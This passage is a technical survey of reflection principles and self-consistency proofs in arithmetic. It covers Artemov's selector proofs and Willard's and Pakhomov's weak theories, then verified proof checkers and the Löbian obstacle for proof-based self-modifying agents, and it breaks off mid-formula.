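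In *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, Heck (2025) proposes treating soundness proofs as attempts to explain why reflection principles are true, not to justify them. An explanation may start from something one already believes, so the circularity is less of a problem. Heck also examines a range of arguments for the implicit commitment thesis and finds none convincing. One supposed consequence of the thesis is that no consistency proof could give a reason to believe that a theory is consistent, because anyone who accepts the theory is already committed to its consistency. If the arguments for the thesis fail, that conclusion loses its support.

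Gheorghiu tries to obtain consistency without a theory of truth by replacing the usual notion of consequence. He uses a semantics due to Tor Sandqvist, in which rules of inference give sentences their meaning and a theory can "support" a sentence that it does not prove. A theory supports ∀xA(x) if it supports A(t) for every term t without variables. In the language of arithmetic, all such terms denote natural numbers. Gheorghiu proves that PA supports Con_PA, although PA does not prove it.

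The rule for "for all" includes the step from every instance to the generalization, so this result resembles uniform reflection. It also depends on the language, because with an unlimited supply of unused names, support and provability coincide, and PA no longer supports Con_PA. As a reason for confidence, the result has the same weakness as a system's proof of its own consistency. A theory supports whatever it proves, so an inconsistent theory would also support its own consistency statement.

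### Trust without a proof

Trust in PA may need no proof if every proof of soundness relies on what it is supposed to establish. Horsten and Leigh (2017) argue in *Truth is Simple* that people are often entitled to rely on reflection principles, and even to believe them, without a justification. In *On Reflection*, Horsten (2021) analyses how a person who accepts a theory can come to know that it is consistent. He concludes that reflection can lead to warranted belief in new mathematical principles without justifying them.

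The notion of entitlement comes from the philosophers Tyler Burge and Crispin Wright. On Brauer's account, believing a theory is part of a larger project of mathematical inquiry, and the project makes sense only if the theory is consistent. A person who rationally pursues the project has a default right to believe what it presupposes. This argument covers more theories than Brauer's own, because the axioms need not be certain. He considers its conclusion weaker, however, because entitlement is generally weaker than justification.

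A project also does not strictly need a consistent theory to succeed. Brauer mentions inconsistent theories whose shortest proofs of a contradiction are far too long for anyone to carry out. Reasoning in such a theory could be entirely reliable in practice.

Horsten and Leigh connect entitlement with a dispute about truth. Some philosophers hold that equivalences like Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A contain everything there is to know about truth. *Reflecting on believability* explains that these equivalences alone are too weak to prove the general clauses about negation, conjunction and "for all", but that they do prove them if one adds uniform reflection. The argument from CT(PA) goes in the opposite direction, deriving reflection from the clauses. Both derivations are mathematically correct, and choosing between them means deciding which principle is acceptable without the other.

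Halbach is not persuaded by Horsten's approach, and would not accept an appeal to entitlement in place of a soundness proof in a logic exam. He points out that soundness proofs are not trivial and that logicians have made bad mistakes even in formulating their calculi. Quine, for example, may have been entitled to believe his system ML consistent when he published it, but it was inconsistent.

That example limits what the default right provides, but it does not refute the view, since defenders can say that the right lapses when someone finds a contradiction. Lajevardi and Salehi call the assumption that PA is sound "something like an article of faith". They hope it is correct but doubt that anyone knows it is. Horsten could agree that there is no independent argument for the assumption and deny that one is needed. The two sides then disagree about whether a belief held without such an argument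 can count as knowledge, which no theorem about PA settles.

### When reflection leads to a contradiction

Halbach himself objects that reflection may turn an apparently reasonable theory into an inconsistent one. If accepting a theory committed people to its soundness, and then to the soundness of each extension, they could end up committed to every sentence. He calls this the overthinking objection.

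One of his examples starts from PA and a truth predicate that applies to all sentences, including those that contain the predicate itself. The axioms state only that truth respects negation, conjunction and "for all". The theory is ω-consistent, proves no arithmetical sentence that PA does not prove, and proves that every sentence provable in pure logic (without identity) is true. He then adds the statement that everything provable in this theory is true, then the same statement for the new theory, and so on. Each finite stage proves only true arithmetical sentences, and so does the union of the stages. But the union is ω-inconsistent, and adding the statement that everything provable in it is true makes it inconsistent.

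Uniform reflection cannot coexist with ω-inconsistency, because it combines the refutations of the single instances into a general denial, which contradicts the existential theorem.

Separating truth predicates by level, as Tarski recommended, is not enough to prevent this. Halbach describes a theory with infinitely many truth predicates, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, each of which applies only to sentences whose truth predicates have higher numbers. The theory proves only true arithmetical sentences, but it becomes inconsistent when uniform reflection for it is added. The levels descend forever, so there is no lowest level to build from.

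A defender of the thesis could reply that these theories were never reasonable. Halbach asks what would then make a theory unreasonable, given that both have only true arithmetical theorems. He suspects implicit commitment is "a delusion". People who accept PA readily accept a theory of truth for it, construct an informal soundness proof, and forget that the proof used more than PA. With less familiar theories, it is not even clear what the extra resources should be.

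For PA, the extra resources are well understood and no contradiction has appeared, so the objection gives no reason to reject Con_PA or the reflection principles for PA. It does count against a general rule that accepting a theory justifies accepting every later reflection. Halbach presents his view as a suspicion, and both of his main examples use unusual truth predicates. He is still looking for a natural theory that becomes inconsistent only after many rounds of local or uniform reflection.

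## Systems that prove a restricted form of their own consistency, 1960–2026

The second incompleteness theorem applies to a consistent theory T that contains PA, and to a sentence Con_T built from a formula that meets D1 to D3. Some theories nevertheless prove something that resembles their own consistency, by using a different formula for provability, by replacing Con_T with a series of sentences, or by giving up part of arithmetic. Several of these results rely on what PA can prove about its own finite parts.

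### The finite parts of PA

For each n, PA↾n is the theory whose axioms are the first n axioms of PA in a fixed order. In 1952 Andrzej Mostowski showed that, for each n, PA proves Con(PA↾n). The proof uses Trueₖ, an arithmetical formula that defines truth for Σₖ sentences.

1. Choose k large enough for the first n axioms. If these axioms led to 0 = 1, they would also do so by a proof in which Trueₖ applies to every line. PA can prove this, because there is a procedure for removing detours through more complex formulas.
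2. PA proves each of the n axioms, and hence that each satisfies Trueₖ.
3. By induction on the number of lines, every line of such a proof satisfies Trueₖ.
4. PA refutes Trueₖ(⌜0 = 1⌝), so no such proof ends in 0 = 1.

One consequence is that no finite number of axioms can replace the infinitely many axioms of PA. If PA↾n implied the rest of PA's axioms, it would prove its own consistency.

Because k grows with n, line 3 needs induction for increasingly complex formulas. PA therefore has a separate proof of Con(PA↾n) for each n, but no proof of ∀n Con(PA↾n). That generalization is equivalent to Con_PA, because any proof of 0 = 1 would use only finitely many axioms. PA does prove that, for every n, Con(PA↾n) is provable in PA. But PA would need uniform reflection to infer from this that every PA↾n is consistent.

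### A different description of the axioms

Feferman (1960), in *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting*, used the finite parts to describe the axioms of PA in an unusual way:

*x is the n-th axiom of PA, for some n, and PA↾n is consistent.*

If PA is consistent, this describes exactly the axioms of PA. Let Con* be the consistency statement built from this description. PA proves Con* as follows:

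1. Suppose 0 = 1 follows from axioms that meet the description.
2. The proof uses finitely many of them. Let the n-th axiom of PA be the last one in the list that it uses.
3. This axiom meets the description, so PA↾n is consistent.
4. All the axioms in the proof belong to PA↾n, so PA↾n is inconsistent, which contradicts line 3.

The corresponding formula for provability meets D1, because for each axiom of PA, PA proves that the axiom meets the description. It also meets D2, because one can still join two proofs. If it met D3 as well, PA could not prove Con*, so D3 must fail. D3 depends on a computation being able to confirm that something is a proof. Here that would require confirming that PA↾n is consistent, which no computation can do in general. Feferman's requirement that a Σ₁ formula represent the axioms rules out this description.

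Someone who doubts PA learns nothing from Con*, because its proof would work just as well if PA were inconsistent. There would then be a first inconsistent part PA↾m, and the description would cover only the axioms before the m-th. The doubter wants to know whether the description covers all the axioms of PA, and in PA the statement that it does is equivalent to Con_PA.

In *My route to arithmetization*, Feferman recalls also using the construction to show that PA + ¬Con_PA is interpretable in PA. This means that one can translate the formulas of PA + ¬Con_PA so that all its theorems become theorems of PA. According to *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016), he also had a general method for turning one provability formula into two others for the same theory, one with a weaker consistency statement and one with a stronger one.

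Rosser-provability restricts which proofs count, much as Feferman's description restricts which axioms count. It disregards any proof of a sentence that comes after a proof of the sentence's negation, so a theory can prove that 0 = 1 is not Rosser-provable. Heck (2019) points out in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* that even Q can prove this about many inconsistent theories, because the first proof of 0 ≠ 1 only has to come before the first proof of 0 = 1. Since inconsistent theories can also pass this test, passing it gives no reassurance that a theory is consistent.

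D1 holds for Rosser-provability, so D2 and D3 cannot both hold. Which of them fails depends on the order of the proofs. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) reports that Bernardi and Montagna, and also Arai, constructed Rosser predicates that satisfy D2, and that Arai constructed another that satisfies D3. Kurahashi (2019) adds in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* that Rosser predicates can meet Hilbert and Bernays's original conditions, so those conditions are not enough to make the sentence "0 ≠ 0 is not provable" unprovable.

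### Consistency as a series

Sergei Artemov, a logician in New York, accepts the second theorem but denies that it shows consistency to be unprovable. He argues that the consistency of PA is not one sentence but an infinite series:

¬Prf_PA(0,⌜0 = 1⌝), ¬Prf_PA(1,⌜0 = 1⌝), ¬Prf_PA(2,⌜0 = 1⌝), …

PA proves every member of the series by calculation if PA is consistent. Artemov agrees that this is not yet a proof of the series in PA, since PA may be unable to establish that it proves them all. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, therefore defines a *selector proof* of a series F₀, F₁, F₂, … in a theory T. It has two parts:

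- a selector, which is a program s that, given n, outputs the code of a proof of Fₙ in T;
- a verifier, which is a proof in T that s does this for every n.

He restricts selectors to primitive recursive functions, whose running time has a bound known in advance.

Artemov claims that mathematicians have always used such proofs. Complete induction, for example, is the principle that if a formula holds of each number whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then it holds of every number. PA proves this for each formula separately, and the textbook proof is a recipe for deriving any instance from ordinary induction. He argues that if such recipes do not count as proofs in PA, then PA does not prove complete induction either.

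The theory T_ω from Turing's progression gives an easy example of a selector proof of consistency. It contains PA and the axiom Con(Tₙ) for each theory Tₙ in the sequence. Given a proof D in T_ω, a program can find an n for which Tₙ contains every axiom used in D. The axiom Con(Tₙ) then implies that D does not end in 0 = 1. T_ω can prove that this method works for every D, although it does not prove the sentence Con(T_ω).

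For PA, the selector takes a proof D and constructs a proof in PA that 0 = 1 is not one of its lines:

1. Form the conjunction of all the lines of D. PA proves it, because every line is a theorem.
2. Choose k so that Trueₖ applies to this conjunction. PA proves that the conjunction satisfies Trueₖ, and hence that every line of D does.
3. PA also proves that 0 = 1 does not satisfy Trueₖ.
4. So PA proves that 0 = 1 is not a line of D.

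PA can verify the procedure, which gives the theorem

PA ⊢ ∀x Prf_PA(s(x),⌜¬Prf_PA(ẋ,⌜0 = 1⌝)⌝).

This theorem is not Con_PA, so it does not conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA can derive ¬Prf_PA(n,⌜0 = 1⌝) from it for each particular number n, because PA proves Prf_PA(m,⌜A⌝) → A for each number m. Selector proofs therefore add no theorems to PA. Making the same inference for all n at once would require uniform reflection.

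Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, describes exactly which selector proofs of consistency the second theorem rules out. He calls a selector proof compact if, for some finite part W of PA, PA proves that all the selector's outputs are proofs in W. PA proves uniform reflection for each of its finite parts. So if a series F(0), F(1), F(2), … has a compact selector proof, PA also proves ∀xF(x), an observation he credits to Elijah Gadsby. A compact selector proof of consistency would therefore give a proof of Con_PA in PA, which the second theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

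### Objections to selector proofs

When Artemov presented the idea in 2019, it caused a dispute on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list. Timothy Chow attacked the principle that a scheme is provable by finitary means if each of its instances is. In *Provability of Consistency* (2019), he objected that a proof of Goldbach's conjecture by any method would then make the conjecture finitarily provable, since each instance is a calculation. The verifier resolves this objection, because a set-theoretic proof of the conjecture might give no reason to think that PA can prove that PA proves every instance.

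Heck's objection is harder to answer. Consider the sentence

∀x Pr_T(⌜¬Prf_T(ẋ,⌜0 = 1⌝)⌝),

which expresses that, for each number, T proves that it does not code a proof of 0 = 1. IΣ₁, the part of PA with induction for Σ₁ formulas, proves this for every formal system T that contains Q, even an inconsistent one:

1. If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including all of these.
2. If T is consistent, no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. Q can check this for each number, and T contains Q.

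IΣ₁ thus proves it for PA + 0 = 1. Artemov replied the next day that he had not proposed this notion and had found it inadequate in his paper. Heck answered that Artemov's consistency proof is simply an informal proof of the same notion.

In his 2024 paper, Artemov considers a selector that works in Heck's way. Given x, the selector checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it writes out the calculation that confirms this. If so, it extends the proof of 0 = 1 to a proof of the false sentence ¬Prf_PA(x,⌜0 = 1⌝), since a contradiction implies everything. This is a selector proof of the series by Artemov's own definition, but he denies that it is a proof of consistency. He also requires a "contentual" proof, an informal argument with a definite subject matter, which shows for each D that D does not contain 0 = 1. The formal selector proof must formalize that argument.

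Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, makes the same distinction. A "scheme-level selector" only outputs the required proofs, while a proper selector collects the axioms that D uses and relies on a proof that they are consistent. Since Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory also proves the consistency of each of its finite parts, Grobner can extend Artemov's method to it.

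In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) answers the complaint that his extra requirement is informal. He says that defenders of the usual view also rely on an informal judgment when they accept Con_PA as a statement of consistency and reject the one based on Rosser-provability. This is true, but their judgment is about what a sentence means, while his is about how someone arrived at a proof and does not make the proof more informative.

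The selector based on Trueₖ has the same weakness as the one Artemov rejects. He states that his method works for every theory that extends PA, so it works for PA + 0 = 1. Let D be the proof that consists of the single axiom 0 = 1. The theory proves that 0 = 1 satisfies Trueₖ, because 0 = 1 is an axiom, and also proves that it does not. From these two results it derives that 0 = 1 is not a line of D, although it is the only line.

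Artemov replies that the informal argument fails if the theory is inconsistent. It does, but only because it assumes that the lines of D are true. Line 1 of the selector's certificate for D asserts everything D asserts, so someone who wondered whether a proof in PA might end in a contradiction would have to trust PA to accept the certificate. Artemov concedes in the 2024 paper that the value of such a proof depends on how much one trusts the theory. The benefit he sees is that one need not trust anything further, whereas adding Con_PA, then the consistency of the resulting theory, and so on, requires new assumptions at every step.

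Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, leaves the philosophical question open but proves a theorem that bears on it. Let F(x) be a formula whose instances a computation can settle. T has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2), … if and only if

T ⊢ Con_T → ∀xF(x).

If T is consistent and proves each F(n), then each F(n) is true, because T would also prove the negation of any false F(n). Conversely, if the implication holds, T proves each F(n). When F(n) is true, T proves it by calculation. When F(n) is false, T is inconsistent by the implication, and so proves F(n) too. T can carry out both arguments.

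A selector proof of T's consistency in T thus amounts to a proof that if T is consistent, T is consistent. This explains why the method succeeds even for inconsistent theories. It also explains why PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con_PA, as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire found in 2019. If PA had one, it would prove that its own consistency implies the consistency of PA + Con_PA, and the second theorem rules that out.

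Selector proofs are more useful for comparing theories. A selector proof in PA that another theory W is consistent shows that W is consistent if PA is. Gadsby reports that Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov used them this way for extensions of PA by "slow" consistency and reflection principles, which are weaker than the ordinary ones.

### Does Con_PA say too much?

In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, Artemov (2025) also argues that the series, rather than the single sentence Con_PA, correctly expresses PA's consistency. In some non-standard models of PA, which contain objects besides the natural numbers, an extra object satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1" although it codes no actual proof. In his view, Con_PA, which is the sentence ∀x¬Prf_PA(x,⌜0 = 1⌝), makes a stronger claim than consistency because it also excludes these objects.

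He is right that PA can prove every member of the series without proving Con_PA. But the extra objects matter only if the quantifier ranges over them. Under the standard interpretation it does not, so Con_PA is true if and only if PA is consistent. His argument would also apply to every other general statement of arithmetic. "Addition is commutative" would have to mean more than that n + m = m + n for all natural numbers, yet nobody concludes that it should be replaced with a series of its instances.

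A proof in the same paper supports the usual view. Artemov uses a truth formula for Σ₁ sentences to formalize the statement that every sentence in the series is true, and shows that PA proves this statement equivalent to Con_PA. A single sentence of arithmetic that asserts the whole series is therefore Con_PA or equivalent to it.

In the 2026 paper, Artemov adds that his result removes a supposed barrier to automated theorem provers and AI systems that verify themselves. By Gadsby's theorem, however, such a system could verify in this way only what already follows from the assumption that it is consistent.

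### Arithmetic without multiplication

From 1993 on, Dan Willard published a series of papers on theories that prove a single sentence expressing their own consistency. These theories treat multiplication as a relation among three numbers, so they can express that z is the product of x and y, but they do not prove that every two numbers have a product. Their function symbols include subtraction and division, which never give a result larger than their largest input.

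The proof of the second theorem has to turn a proof of A into a longer proof that A is provable. A theory can formalize this step only if it can prove that large enough codes exist. Doubling the number 2 ten times gives 2,048, but squaring it ten times gives a number with 309 digits. A theory that has addition but not multiplication cannot in general prove that the numbers produced by repeated squaring exist, so the argument that would derive a contradiction from its consistency statement fails.

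In Willard's theories, the consistency statement is itself an axiom. He uses a construction like the diagonal lemma to write a sentence meaning roughly "No contradiction follows from the other axioms together with this sentence". Adding such a sentence to PA makes it inconsistent, by the second incompleteness theorem, but Willard proves from outside that his weaker theories remain consistent. The proof inside the theory is one line long and is not evidence that the theory is consistent, since an inconsistent theory could have the same axiom. The evidence is Willard's proof, which needs stronger assumptions than those of the theory.

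Whether a theory can assert its own consistency also depends on the kind of proof. In Willard's theories with addition, the consistency axiom is about semantic tableaux. A tableau proves a sentence by starting from its negation and breaking it into parts until every possibility contains a contradiction. Unlike an ordinary proof, it cannot infer C from B and B → C. The two methods prove the same sentences, but converting an ordinary proof into a tableau can make it enormously longer, and a weak theory may be unable to prove that the longer version exists. Such a theory can therefore assert that no tableau proves a contradiction without asserting the same of ordinary proofs. The survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) notes that these notions of consistency behave differently in different theories.

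*A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) reports that two of Willard's tableau theories can no longer assert their own consistency if one adds the assumption that any two integers have a product. They can, however, include a generalized form of the floating-point multiplication that computers use.

### A set theory with only finite commitments

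Willard's theories contain their own consistency as an axiom. Pakhomov (2019), in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*, found a theory, H_<ω, that proves its own consistency from axioms about sets. The consistency statement is natural and concerns ordinary proofs, not tableaux.

H_<ω proves the existence of each hereditarily finite set, meaning a finite set whose members are finite sets, whose members are also finite sets, and so on. These sets can represent the numbers 0, 1, 2, …, so the theory proves separately that each number exists. Yet any finite selection of its axioms holds in some finite structure. The axioms of Q cannot all hold in a finite structure, because they make 0, S0, SS0 and so on all different. H_<ω therefore does not interpret Q, so it is outside the scope of a strong version of the second theorem by Pavel Pudlák, according to which no consistent theory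 that interprets Q proves its own consistency.

To prove that H_<ω establishes its own consistency, Pakhomov compares it with elementary arithmetic (EA), which consists of Q, induction for Δ₀ formulas and the axiom that 2ˣ exists for every x. Up to a translation between the languages, H_<ω proves a Π₁ sentence if and only if EA proves that the sentence holds for every number n for which a tower of n exponentials, 2^(2^(2^…)), exists. EA proves this restricted form of H_<ω's consistency. If a proof's code is small enough for such a tower to exist, the axioms the proof uses hold in a finite structure, and the tower guarantees enough numbers to describe that structure and check every line of the proof in it.

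The drawback is that the theory cannot prove any sentence that holds only in infinite structures. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, and any finitely many of the theory's axioms hold in some finite structure. Such a structure has a largest number, so the theory does not prove that every number has a successor or that there are infinitely many primes. Willard's theories with addition are less limited, but they do not guarantee a product for every pair of numbers, so they cannot prove in general that n² or 2ⁿ exists. The usual proof that there is no largest prime multiplies primes together, so it cannot be carried out in these theories as it stands.

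Few people would doubt H_<ω. For those who did, the finite structures would be a better reason to trust it than its proof of its own consistency. Any contradiction would have to follow from axioms that are all true in one of those structures, and axioms that are true in the same structure cannot lead to a contradiction.

| Approach | Premise dropped | What the theory proves | What a doubter gains |
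|---|---|---|---|
| Feferman's description, Rosser-provability | the formula for provability meets D1 to D3 | no contradiction follows once suspect axioms or proofs are excluded | nothing, since the exclusion may remove the very contradiction in question |
| Artemov's selector proofs | consistency is a single sentence | for every number, PA proves that it does not code a proof of 0 = 1 | nothing about PA, but sometimes a proof that another theory is consistent if PA is |
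| Willard's theories, Pakhomov's H_<ω | the theory has enough arithmetic | its own consistency, in some of Willard's theories only for tableaux | nothing from Willard's axiom and little from Pakhomov's proof; the better evidence comes from outside |

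## Proof checkers and software agents that rely on their own proofs, 2006–2026

Programs now check many mathematical proofs, as well as proofs that other programs and circuits work as intended. A proof checker implements a formal system, and it can fail because the system is inconsistent or because the program contains a mistake. Since 2006 several groups have tried to rule out both problems by proving a checker correct, sometimes with the checker itself.

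### Checking the kernel of HOL Light

HOL Light is a checker for higher-order logic (HOL), which has variables for functions and sets as well as for individual objects. Only its kernel, about 400 lines of OCaml code, can create a theorem. The rest of the program has to call the kernel to create one, so a mistake elsewhere can make a proof fail but cannot produce a theorem without a proof.

In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison (2006) set out to verify the program's kernel. Earlier HOL programs had contained mistakes, mostly in how they renamed variables. One example starts with the function that returns y for every input x. If a program replaces y with x without first renaming the input, the result is a function that returns its own input, which soon leads to a contradiction.

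By the second incompleteness theorem, HOL does not prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Harrison therefore used HOL Light to prove two neighbouring results:

- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with an additional axiom I proves that HOL is consistent.

Both proofs interpret the formulas in a universe of sets and show that every theorem is true there. HOL starts from a type of individuals and a type with the two truth values, and for any two types it has a type of functions from one to the other. The axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many individuals. Without this axiom, the interpretation needs only one individual. Every type is then finite, and one infinite set, which HOL can prove exists, has room for all of them.

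With the axiom of infinity, the individuals need an infinite set such as the natural numbers. Further types need the set of all sets of numbers, then the set of all sets of those, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any set is large enough to contain this whole series. Axiom I states that there is a size larger than that of the natural numbers such that, if κ is any smaller size, 2^κ is smaller too. Ordinary Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory proves that such a size exists. The two proofs are otherwise almost identical.

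Neither result would help someone who doubts HOL as a theory, because one assumes more than HOL and the other leaves out the axiom of infinity, the axiom most open to doubt. But Harrison was mainly worried about programming mistakes. Nearly all the known ones lead to a contradiction even without that axiom, so a proof about the system without it would have exposed them.

A mistake in HOL Light might also have caused it to accept an invalid consistency proof. Harrison thinks a mistake nobody had noticed elsewhere is unlikely to show up in just this proof. HOL Light can export its proofs for checking in Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but a very different internal structure.

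The 2006 proof does not cover the rules for introducing definitions. Its model of the OCaml code is only approximate, because it leaves out exceptions, comparison of memory addresses and functions that fail to terminate. The proof also assumes that the compiler, operating system and hardware work correctly.

### Later checkers

In *HOL with Definitions*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues extended the soundness proof to the rules for definitions. They also generated an implementation of the kernel in the language CakeML and proved that it follows the rules of inference. Kumar (2016) combined the kernel with a verified CakeML compiler, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. The soundness proof still needs a universe of sets large enough to interpret HOL, which has to be assumed because the proof is itself in higher-order logic.

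In 2020, the MetaCoq project published a verified checker for the core language of Coq, which its developers renamed Rocq in 2025. In Coq, a proof is a program, and checking the proof means checking the program's type. MetaCoq assumes that every correctly typed program in the core language terminates. This assumption implies that Coq's logic is consistent, so Coq could prove the assumption only if Coq were inconsistent.

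Lean, the checker behind a large shared library of mathematics, had not come as far. In 2019 Mario Carneiro proved on paper that its logic is consistent if set theory is consistent with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are sizes so large that ordinary set theory cannot prove they exist. In 2024 he presented Lean4Lean, a checker for Lean written in Lean. It could check the library, but the formal proof of its correctness was still incomplete.

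Jared Davis's checker Milawa is a useful case for the question of self-trust, because it can replace its own checking program while running. Let T be its logic. Before accepting a new program, Milawa requires a proof in T that whatever the new program accepts has a proof in T:

T ⊢ Accepts(⌜A⌝) → Pr_T(⌜A⌝).

This is weaker than proving that whatever the new program accepts is true. When the new program accepts A, T proves Pr_T(⌜A⌝), and Milawa then counts A as a theorem. If T is 1-consistent, it proves Pr_T(⌜A⌝) only when A has a proof in T, so the replacement adds no theorems. If T were like PA + ¬Con_PA, which proves that every sentence is provable, the same step would admit every sentence. Davis and Magnus Myreen later proved Milawa sound down to its machine code, using another HOL checker that the proof assumes is sound.

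### An agent that acts only on proofs

Milawa's method works because someone can check a particular sentence after the new program has accepted it. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a paper about programs that cannot wait for such a check. An agent here is a program that chooses actions, which can include building another agent or rewriting its own code. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the basic problem as one of trust, namely how an agent can establish that the agents it creates will pursue similar goals.

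In the simplest case, agent 1 takes an action only if a formal system T proves that the action achieves some goal. Let Γ be the sentence "the goal is achieved", and let Act₂(b) mean that agent 2 takes the action with number b. Agent 2 uses the same rule and the same system T. Agent 1 needs a proof in T that building agent 2 achieves the goal:

1. By inspecting agent 2's code, T proves that if agent 2 takes an action b, then T proves Act₂(b) → Γ.
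2. Suppose T also proves that agent 2, once built, takes some action b.
3. T then proves that for this b, Act₂(b) holds and Pr_T(⌜Act₂(b) → Γ⌝) holds.
4. To get from Pr_T(⌜Act₂(b) → Γ⌝) to Act₂(b) → Γ, T needs the principle "if T proves A, then A" for this sentence.
5. With that principle, Γ follows, and agent 1 may build agent 2.

The action b is unknown when agent 1 searches for its proof, so T would need the principle in step 4 for all b at once. By Löb's theorem, T can prove it only if T already proves

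∀b(Act₂(b) → Γ).

This means that the goal is achieved whatever agent 2 does. If T can prove that, agent 2's reasoning is irrelevant. If it cannot, agent 1 is not allowed to build agent 2, even though both use the same rule and axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe a more flexible agent with the same difficulty. The agent has a default action for each observation. A clever but untrusted program, the suggester, may propose another action, together with a proof that this action's expected utility is at least that of the default. If the proof is correct, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise, it takes the default.

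Anyone who believes that T proves only truths can see that this agent does at least as well as its default. An agent that uses T cannot repeat the argument for a successor of the same design, because the argument assumes that T is sound. By Löb's theorem, T could justify the successor this way only if T proved that every action available to the successor is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst choice available.

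Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, considers a successor that serves only as an assistant, proving theorems and reporting them to the main agent. Suppose the assistant reports that it has proved A in T, and A would justify some action. The main agent can conclude from the report that A is provable in T, but it cannot in general infer A within T. It could check the assistant's proof line by line, but this takes time and the outcome is never in doubt. Similarly, T may have a short proof that A has a proof too long for any computer to write out.

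The programmer can easily fix both cases by allowing the agent to act on a proof of Pr_T(⌜A⌝) as well as on a proof of A. Milawa takes the same step, which is safe if T is 1-consistent. The fix does not help agent 1 build agent 2, because agent 1 has only the general claim that agent 2 will act on some proof, and no particular sentence A to apply the step to.

### Weaker successors and a parameter

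Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered partial repairs. The simplest gives each successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be a trusted theory, such as Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), and let Tₙ₊₁ add uniform reflection for Tₙ to the axioms of Tₙ. An agent using T₇ can prove what it needs about a successor using T₆, which can do the same for a successor using T₅, and so on. The seventh successor uses T₀ and cannot approve another. Indexing the theories by ordinals allows a higher starting point, but the chain of successors still ends because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

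The other repair keeps the same system for all agents and adds a parameter. In a version that is easy to state, T is PA with a new constant κ, whose value the axioms leave open, and with the following axiom for each sentence A(κ):

κ > 0 ∧ Pr_T(⌜A(κ)⌝) → A(κ − 1).

So if T proves something about κ, it holds for the next smaller number. T is sound whatever natural number κ stands for:

1. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, because κ > 0 is false.
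2. Suppose the axioms are true when κ is n. Then every theorem A(κ) of T is true when κ is n.
3. The new axioms are therefore true when κ is n + 1.

An agent using T can now look for a proof that its action leads to no disaster within κ steps. A successor with the same rule acts only if T proves that no disaster happens within κ steps of the successor's action. The original agent can infer from this that no disaster happens within κ − 1 steps of that action, and if it has checked the first step itself, it has covered all κ steps. The successor can approve another successor in the same way, and the series can continue indefinitely. Since the theorems of T hold for every value of κ, the whole series is safe for any finite number of steps.

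However, the agents can work only toward goals that can be divided into steps like this. If Γ does not mention κ, T proves the reflection principle for Γ only on the condition that κ > 0. T never proves κ > 0, because it would then prove its own consistency.

### Putting a task off for ever

An endless series of agents that each trust the next may never act, a problem Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. They describe an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice with the same program at the next step. If the agent can trust its later self completely, it can prove that waiting is acceptable. At the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed, so it concludes that the button gets pressed either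 way. It therefore waits, and because the same reasoning applies at every step, it waits for ever.

If the agent used a single system T with "if T proves A, then A" for every A, the paradox would be no surprise, because T would be inconsistent by Löb's theorem and would prove every statement, including that waiting is acceptable. But the paradox also arises for consistent systems. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains an infinite series of consistent theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each theory proves uniform reflection for the next. This seems to solve the problem of the descending series, because an agent using any of these theories can trust a successor that uses the next one.

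Let agent i use Tᵢ. It spends a limited time looking for a proof in Tᵢ that some later agent will press the button, and it presses the button if it finds none. Tᵢ can then argue as follows:

1. Either agent i + 1 presses the button or it does not.
2. If it does not, it has found a proof in Tᵢ₊₁ that a later agent will press the button.
3. By reflection for Tᵢ₊₁, a later agent will press the button.
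4. In either case, some agent after agent i presses the button.

This proof is short, so every agent finds it if the time limit is generous enough, and no agent presses the button.

Each agent's search is limited, so a computation can settle whether that agent presses the button. The sentence "some agent presses the button" is therefore Σ₁, and T₀ proves it although it is false. T₀ also proves of each individual agent that it does not press the button. So T₀, though consistent, is not 1-consistent, like PA + ¬Con_PA, with agents in place of codes of proofs.

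Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a general theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in an infinite series contains PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only non-standard models. In such a model, one can picture the button being pressed at a time later than any ordinary number of steps.

An agent that uses ZFC without any reflection for ZFC cannot make the inference in line 3. It therefore has no proof that waiting is acceptable, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares regard the Löbian obstacle as what keeps a ZFC-based agent from procrastinating, and they warn that any way of removing the obstacle may bring the paradox back.

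### A sound series for goals of avoidance

The fault lies in trusting later agents about Σ₁ sentences. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, avoids it by restricting trust to Π₁ sentences. Let ψ(n) mean that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. The theories, which Paul Christiano and Fallenstein devised together, are

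Tₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁)).

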